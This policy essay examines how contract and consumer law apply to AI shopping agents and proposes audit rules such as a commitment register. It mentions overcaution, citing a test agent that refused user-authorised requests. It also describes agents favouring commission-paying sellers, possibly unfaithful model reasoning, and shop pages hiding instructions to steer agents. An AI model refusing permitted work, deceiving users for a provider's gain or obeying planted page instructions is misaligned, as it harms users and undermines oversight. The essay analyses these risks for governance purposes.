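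The E-SIGN Act, a federal law passed in 2000, similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because a program helped to form it, but adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. The couple could argue that accepting an ink subscription went beyond their request for a printer, so the agent's action wasn't theirs. The shop would reply that they chose the agent, gave it a card and sent it to the checkout. The 1999 Act assumes that software can act only within its preset programming. Its official comment adds that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the Act's definition of such software accordingly. The comment doesn't settle whether the couple are bound when their agent misreads a vague request.

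The 1999 Act also has a rule for mistakes, which works in stages:

1. A person makes an error while dealing with a seller's program.
2. The program gives them no chance to prevent or correct it.
3. On discovering the error, the person promptly tells the seller that they didn't intend the purchase.
4. They take reasonable steps to return what they received, and haven't used it or benefited from it.

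Someone who meets all these conditions can cancel the transaction. For example, a person who typed 11 printers instead of 1 could cancel the order if the website had not shown a confirmation page.

The couple would struggle to use this rule because it refers to an error made by an individual, and their software made this one. Most shops also show a summary page before payment, where the buyer can correct errors. AP2's approval screen would give the couple another chance to do so, and this safeguard could weaken their legal claim if they didn't read the screen carefully.

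The couple could still rely on the general law of mistake. A court may release someone from a contract if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know about it. This argument could work against a shop that ticked the box because it expected buyers to miss it. But the couple would have to go to court over an $8 subscription.

Consumer protection law may still forbid what contract law allows. The federal law that the FTC used against Amazon Prime requires sellers to get express informed consent before charging for a subscription, though only public authorities can enforce it. Some states go further. California, for example, treats goods as a gift if they were sent under an automatic renewal without the customer's affirmative consent, so the couple might be able to keep the ink.

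### Does consumer law need to change?

Rida thinks existing European law provides most of what is needed, because a person always gives the consent, directly or through a representative, and courts can apply familiar tests for mistake and fraud. Rida also argues against judging sellers by the abilities of an agent instead of those of a human consumer, because people could lose protection by using an agent if the law then expected more of them. The CMA's guidance likewise applies current law to AI agents instead of proposing new rules.

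Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies also defended existing EU law, telling the European Commission that it already addressed harmful online practices. The companies had an interest in avoiding new obligations, and they were discussing digital services in general, not shopping agents.

Christoph Busch, a legal scholar, argues that consumer law has to change because it assumes that a person makes each purchase. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarises his view that EU law must explicitly cover agents and work when machines carry out transactions. Malloch and Rust also question whether it will still make sense to judge a practice by its effect on the "average consumer", which is one of the law's central tests.

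In shopping experiments, Cherep and colleagues found that the order of two product pages changed agents' choices much more than people's. A seller could therefore design a page that hardly influences human visitors but sways most agents, and a court that asked only how an average person would react might find nothing wrong with it. A separate test for agents would be difficult to write, though, because models react differently to the same page and can change after an update.

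The case for new law on ticked boxes is weak in the EU and the UK, because the existing rule already produces the right result. The practical difficulty is that people have to notice a charge before they can claim it back. The case for new law is stronger for purchases that a user never reviews, because it is unclear whether information given to an agent counts as information given to its user.

Neither side has a good answer to the insurance example. Courts and regulators usually examine one seller and one transaction at a time, and none of the five insurers necessarily did anything wrong. Only the agent's provider was involved in all five policies. Its duties depend on a contract it wrote and on general fairness standards that no court has yet applied to this situation.

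### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. The Commission notes in the proposal's explanatory text (*Digital Fairness Act*, 2026) that the old law predates subscription-based digital services and personalisation. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the proposal also covers AI agents acting on people's behalf.

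The current law is a directive, which each country has to put into its own legislation. The new law would be a regulation and apply directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would let the Commission investigate some widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU law already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that other consumer and data protection laws govern. The new ban would apply to every business that sells to consumers through an online interface. It would include a list of designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law.

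This ban might not cover a page built to mislead software. Suppose a shop hides instructions for visiting agents to keep the ink subscription. No human reads them, so they don't deceive a consumer directly. A regulator would have to argue that they distort the consumer's economic behaviour through the agent. The Commission's power to extend the list could help, since sellers will probably find new ways to influence agents faster than legislators can respond.

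In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome several of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it can protect people well when they use AI agents. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks it still leaves too much of the work to users. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That figure covers the whole proposal, and most of the harm presumably comes from practices aimed at people rather than at their AI agents.

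The European Parliament and the national governments have not yet taken positions, and both can change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. EU laws of this size usually take more than a year to negotiate, so companies probably won't have to comply before 2028.

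## Rules for auditing agents that enrol their users

Unwanted commitments are easy to miss as they build up unless someone reviews them all together. An audit does this by comparing what an agent has started for a user with what the user would keep. Seven rules would make such audits possible and prevent some of the problems they would otherwise find. Published frameworks for agents contain parts of most of these rules, and the rest are proposals drawn from pensions, subscriptions and shopping agents.

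### What published frameworks already cover

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is for organisations that use agents, but much of it would also suit a household. It recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and suggests letting users set an amount above which the agent must ask. It also recommends keeping a central catalogue of agents and their permissions, and granting authority only for a set time or session.

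The AI AGENT Act, which was before a US Senate committee in July 2026, would turn some of this into law. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the draft bill, lists several duties that users could not sign away. An agent would have to give the user real-time records of its actions. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, or pass its authority to another agent without specific consent. But Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the bill concerns agents that act on platforms with at least 50 million US customers. It may not cover a sign-up with a small scanning service.

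In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that companies that build or run consumer agents should owe their users a legal duty of loyalty. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) suggests that providers accept specific duties by contract instead of waiting for the law. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included such duties.

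The table compares the seven rules with these documents.

| Rule | Already in a framework or bill | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment register | Records of an agent's actions (AI AGENT Act); catalogue of agents and permissions (IMDA) | One list per person, covering every agent |
| Duplicate check | None | Search the register before signing up |
| Explicit choice | Approval for high-stakes actions (IMDA, Genasci Smith and colleagues) | A threshold based on total expected cost |
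| Expiry | Short-lived permissions (IMDA, Genasci Smith and colleagues) | Expiry of unused paid services after a warning |
| Periodic review | Sampled checks of an agent's work (IMDA) | A review by the user of everything still running |
| Easy exit | Easy withdrawal of the agent's authority (AI AGENT Act) | Easy cancellation of what the agent started |
| Disclosure of commission | Disclosure of commercial links (Genasci Smith and colleagues) | A test of whether commission changes the agent's choice |

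### A register for each person

The register would list everything that agents have started for a user, including free trials and permissions. Part of the couple's register might look like this:

| Commitment | How it began | Cost | Last used | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink subscription | The shop ticked it; the agent left it | $8 a month | This month | Shop's website |
| Cloud storage | The agent chose it to store scans | $8 a month | This month | Download scans, then close account |
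| Scanning service | The agent started a free trial | $12 a month after the trial | Once, in April | Account page |
| Paper reorders | The couple gave permission | Varies | Last month | Agent's settings |

The agent would add each entry before paying or granting access. IMDA prefers limits built into a system to instructions in a prompt, so the payment software could block each payment until its entry exists. Once a month, the agent would compare the register with the couple's card statement and flag any recurring charge that has no entry. The statement can't replace the register, because free trials and permissions don't appear on it.

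The AI AGENT Act's records would serve a different purpose from a register of commitments. A log of actions might contain thousands of lines about pages opened and forms filled in without making clear which subscriptions are still running. The bill would also let users tell an agent to delete its records, whereas a register has to keep an entry for as long as the commitment lasts.

Australia's tax office could merge forgotten pension accounts because it had a list covering every fund. The engineer Alexey Grigorev ended up with duplicate cloud services because his software had no list of the existing ones.

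The agent's stated reason for a purchase is the register entry most likely to be wrong. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and Goodman notes that dependable explanations are not yet available. The register should therefore record facts that someone can check, such as the user's instruction and whether the shop had already ticked the box.

### Checking for duplicates before signing up

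Before starting anything new, the agent would search the register for something that does the same job. It would also have to read existing contracts, since the couple's home insurance already covers phones and laptops. If the existing product were good enough, the agent would use it. If a new one were better, the agent would start it before cancelling the old one, so the couple would never go without.

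The closest precedent is Australia's stapling rule, which requires employers to look for an existing pension account before opening a new one. The frameworks for agents have no similar rule, perhaps because they focus on harmful actions and buying a second storage plan looks harmless.

The check will make mistakes in both directions. Two backup services might be wasteful for one family and a sensible precaution for another. If a home policy covered phones only inside the house, an agent that declined phone insurance would leave the couple with a gap they discovered only when they made a claim. The agent should therefore tell them what it declined and which existing contract it relied on.

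### Asking before large or lasting commitments

Most spending limits apply to single payments, which makes subscriptions look cheap. With a limit of $100 per payment, the agent would have to ask before buying a $150 printer but could accept an $8-a-month ink subscription without asking. If the subscription lasted 34 months, the average estimated from card data, it would cost $272. The limit should apply to the expected total, the monthly price multiplied by the likely number of months.

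Small commitments also need a combined limit. Suppose the couple had let the agent take on up to $400 a year in new commitments without asking. Told to keep the household insured, the agent could have bought the $336 home policy in January. Phone insurance in March, at $108 a year, would have brought the total to $444, so the agent would have had to ask first. The limit applies only to new commitments, so unlike a cap on payments, it would not interrupt the home policy.

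Above either threshold, the agent would ask the user to make an active choice, with neither answer preselected and the total expected cost shown alongside. Genasci Smith and colleagues support this kind of targeted consent but oppose requiring approval for every action, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* likewise emphasises human control before high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's Claude apps already let users allow, block or require approval for each type of action.

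An agent can also become too cautious. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini a contract setting out its duties and a file of the user's limits and preferences, then tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. The model gave the user a chance to confirm in all 40, but an AI judge found its overall response satisfactory in only 33. One recurring problem was that it refused requests the user had authorised.

The couple might also fail to answer. IMDA recommends blocking an action when nobody is available to approve it. This works well for new subscriptions, but blocking a home insurance renewal would end the cover. The couple should decide in advance what the agent does if they don't reply.

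### Ending what nobody uses

Permissions are the easiest commitments to end because users can grant them again in seconds. A permission could expire when the task ends or after 90 days without use. Existing products are inconsistent about when permissions expire. IMDA describes Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, in which permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run commands can last indefinitely for a given project or command.

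If the couple hadn't used a paid service for three months, the agent would warn them, state the yearly cost and what they would lose by cancelling, then wait 30 days. If they didn't reply, it would cancel a service they could easily restart, such as video streaming, but not insurance, backup storage or roadside assistance.

This exception addresses the main objection to expiry, that people can lose cover they still rely on, as could happen under Australia's 16-month rule. It would also leave people paying for some policies they have forgotten. The couple can cancel those later, but someone whose health has worsened may be unable to replace a cancelled policy.

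The agent may also misjudge what people use. It might see that nobody has opened the streaming service on a laptop and miss that a child watches it every day on the television. Warnings should go to an address or phone that the couple check themselves, not to an email account that the agent manages.

### Reviewing everything still running

Twice a year, the agent would go through the register with the couple and ask of each item, "Would you sign up for this today at this price?" It would start with the most expensive items and any that the couple had never chosen, had stopped using or were now paying more for. The agent would not offer a button to keep everything, so the couple would have to decide on each item, much as people incidentally have to when a payment card is replaced.

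Companies already review samples of their agents' work. IMDA describes Dayos, whose agent handles low-risk support requests, such as password resets, without a human engineer. These make up about 60% of all requests, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. Sampling suits Dayos because all of these actions are reversible and the company knows what a correct password reset looks like. It works less well for a household's subscriptions, because only the household knows which ones it still wants.

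The review itself can become a habit. Someone facing 40 questions may answer yes to all of them just to finish. Splitting the list into shorter sessions would help, as would skipping cheap items that the household clearly uses every week.

### Making the exit as easy as the entry

Before signing up, the agent would find out how to cancel and record the method. If it can join with one click but the couple would have to cancel by phone, it should ask them first, even if the price is below the threshold. Afterwards, an instruction such as "stop the ink" should be enough for the agent to cancel. The Amazon Prime settlement put a similar duty on the seller.

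Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give users a "transparent, easily implementable method to revoke" an agent's authority. It would also require a way to notify large platforms promptly of the revocation. But revoking an agent's authority doesn't end the subscriptions it started, and could make them harder to cancel if the agent created the accounts and holds the passwords. A provider should therefore hand over the register and all login details when a user leaves.

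An agent can't make a seller cooperate, and some sellers may block agents or insist on speaking to the account holder. Very easy cancellation is also risky if the agent misunderstands an instruction, so it should ask the user to confirm once before cancelling anything that would be hard to replace.

### Disclosing and testing commissions

Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents are not ready* that people tend to assume an agent will act in their interest and report honestly. A provider that earns a commission from a storage company has an incentive to do otherwise. Genasci Smith and colleagues say US law does not specifically require providers to disclose such conflicts of interest, and want them to reveal referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing. UK guidance already expects comparison services to disclose their links with suppliers.

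When the agent proposes a purchase, it would state the commission and the best alternative that pays none, and record both in the register. It should also say when the product belongs to the company that made the agent, since that company can profit from steering users to its own services without paying a commission.

Disclosure alone may not help much. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that users need time and knowledge to act on it, and may never see the options the agent rejected. In their example, an AI travel agent books a more expensive hotel affiliated with its provider without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. Senator Mark Warner would allow affiliate links as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the user's, but someone has to check that the agent meets this condition.

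A single purchase rarely shows whether an agent favoured a seller because, as Goodman observes, an honest mistake about what a user wants can be hard to distinguish from favouritism. An auditor could run the same requests many times with the commission switched on and off, keeping the products and prices the same. If the agent chooses a given hotel in 30% of attempts without a commission and 45% with one, the commission is influencing its choices. Greenwood also tests for this influence and reports no failures, but only two of the 40 consumer scenarios involved a payment from a seller.

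### Five measures and a worked audit

An auditor needs a consistent way to count commitments. A commitment counts as entered by default if the user never made an explicit choice about it, whether the shop ticked it, the agent picked it or an old permission covered it. If a household has two storage plans that do the same job, one is a duplicate. A commitment is unused if nobody has used it in the past six months, though this test doesn't apply to products such as insurance. The reversal rate is the share of commitments entered by default that the user ends after being shown them.

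Suppose an auditor finds 40 commitments in the couple's register, each costing $12 a month. The agent entered 22 of them by default, six are duplicates and ten have gone unused. When the couple see the 22 default entries, they cancel nine of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share entered by default | 22 ÷ 40 | 55% |
| Duplicate rate | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| Share unused | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |
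| Yearly cost of all commitments | 40 × $12 × 12 | $5,760 |
| Yearly cost of duplicates | 6 × $12 × 12 | $864 |
| Reversal rate | 9 ÷ 22 | 41% |

The nine cancelled commitments cost $1,296 a year. If the couple had an 18% chance each month of noticing each one without the review, the review saves them about $490. Going through the 22 default entries would take 11 minutes, at half a minute each.

A reversal rate of 41% doesn't prove that the agent chose badly, because some of the nine commitments the couple ended may have been useful when they began. The auditor should also show the couple the 18 commitments they chose themselves. If they end four of those, or 22%, the gap of 19 percentage points is a better guide to the harm done by defaults than the 41%. The comparison works best when the two sets of commitments are of similar age and type.

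One household also provides little evidence about an agent. With 22 default entries, the reversal rate has a 95% range of about 23% to 61% from random variation alone. A provider with thousands of users could measure the rate far more precisely.

Providers could improve any single figure without helping users. An agent that asks about everything has a low default share, even if the user approves each request without reading it. A review screen with "keep" already selected would lower the reversal rate. But the rate also falls when an agent cancels unwanted services before the review, which is what users want. Auditors therefore need to consider all five measures together and see the screens users saw.

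### Why a low opt-out rate proves little

A provider might report that users cancel only 4.5% of the commitments its agent starts by default, and conclude that the other 95.5% are welcome. Let u be the share of default entries that users don't want, and a the chance that someone with an unwanted entry notices it and cancels. If nobody cancels anything they want, the opt-out rate is

O = u × a.

The cancellation rate O is 4.5% if 5% of enrolments are unwanted and users catch 90% of those, and about the same if 41% are unwanted and users catch only 11%. The provider can't tell from its cancellation records which is true. Pension savers who stay at a default contribution rate for years present the same problem.

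A random sample can separate the two cases. Whenever the agent is about to enrol someone by default, it would have a small chance of asking them to choose instead, with neither answer preselected. The selection has to be random because the agent might otherwise ask only about purchases it was unsure of.

Suppose a provider's agent is about to start 10,000 storage plans. It asks 500 randomly chosen users whether they want one, and 300 (60%) say yes. Of the users enrolled by default, 96% still have the plan three months later. At least 36% of them would then be paying for a plan they would have declined, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

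This interpretation assumes that people's answers reflect what they want. Some will say no because they are busy, and others might have come to like the plan if they had tried it. The provider should count people who don't answer separately, and ask both groups again after six months. Employees who had to make an active choice about their pension did not seem to choose carelessly, so active choice is a reasonable benchmark. The test would burden few users, since most would never see the extra question.

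### Prompts that people stop reading

Asking more questions may not help people who already approve requests out of habit, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to the website Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands from a coding agent, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model trained to recognise risky commands, blocked 89%.

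Anthropic used these results to support a product change that reduces the number of prompts, so it had an interest in them. Dangerous commands are also harder to recognise than an $8 monthly charge. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to leave routine checks to software. The duplicate check, for instance, would involve the user only if it found a problem.

New commitments are also much rarer than commands. If the couple's 22 default entries began over three years, asking about each would have meant about seven questions a year. Those questions could still get lost among the agent's other requests, so they should look different from requests for permission to open a file, and appear less often.

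IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. A very low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean people are approving without thinking. A low rate can also mean the agent makes good proposals, so an auditor would need to compare what people approved with what they keep at the next review.

### What a register could reveal

A complete list of someone's commitments is sensitive because it might include a medication delivery, a debt adviser or a dating service. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that agents with access to many kinds of data can infer illness, financial distress or immigration status that a user never disclosed. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of setting a person's price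 using data about them. A seller who knew what the couple already paid for storage could use that figure to price a new plan.

The register doesn't need to contain card numbers. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that banks already fear shopping agents could expose these numbers. The register could stay encrypted on the user's device or with a company that sells no other service. Agents could ask it limited questions, such as "Does this person have phone insurance?", and receive only a yes or no. The register would record each question, because a dishonest agent could learn a lot by asking hundreds. Auditors would normally receive totals rather than names of services.

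Some risk would remain, but a list of commitments reveals far less than the bank records and email that agents already search for unwanted subscriptions. If agents used a register for most checks, they might need that access less often.

### Several agents serving one person

The couple might have a shopping agent, an assistant built into their phones and another from their bank. Each could keep perfect records of its own purchases and still buy insurance that another had already bought. The AI AGENT Act would stop an agent from passing on its authority without permission, but a user could still hire three agents separately.

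All of a user's agents would have to use the same register and share one yearly allowance for new commitments. Before buying, an agent would reserve the category, such as "phone insurance", so that two agents working at the same time didn't both buy it. Goodman notes that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to one of them, so each entry would name the agent responsible.

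A register that works across different agents requires a common format and a reliable way to identify them. NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its first paper is about whether existing login and identity standards could work for agents, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. Such standards would help confirm who is writing to a register. Companies would still need a reason to take part, since a provider that wants to keep customers may prefer a register that works only with its own agent.

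### Who should audit

Providers have the most complete data and can calculate the measures easily, but they also control the records and may profit from the purchases. AustralianSuper had all the records it needed and still left duplicate accounts unmerged for years. A provider's own audit is useful for finding faults, but it is weak evidence that its agent is serving users well.

Users can't fill this gap by suing. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that people often can't see when an agent has steered them towards a worse product, and that each person's loss is usually small. They propose making companies report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. A duplicate $12 storage plan would probably never qualify, so providers should also publish the five measures each year for all users combined.

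An independent auditor could better test those figures by drawing its own random sample, contacting users directly and comparing their registers with payment records. Tamper-resistant logs would make it harder for a provider to remove embarrassing entries. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, whose payroll agent records every step in such a log, including blocked actions.

The AI AGENT Act would let the FTC recognise independent certification bodies, and Davis Wright Tremaine explains that certification would create a presumption that the agent complies with the law. Because this presumption is valuable, it should depend on results from real users, including the random sample given an active choice, and not only on a laboratory test. If providers select and pay their certifiers, the FTC should be able to repeat some audits.

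Goodman doubts that the FTC can be fully independent, because a 2026 Supreme Court decision upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. Publishing the measures would reduce reliance on any one regulator, since consumer groups and competitors could examine them too.

These rules work poorly for someone who runs open-source agent software at home, because there may be no company to certify or fine. The user's bank or digital wallet could still check for recurring charges missing from the register. This check would miss free trials and permissions, so users would have to check those themselves.
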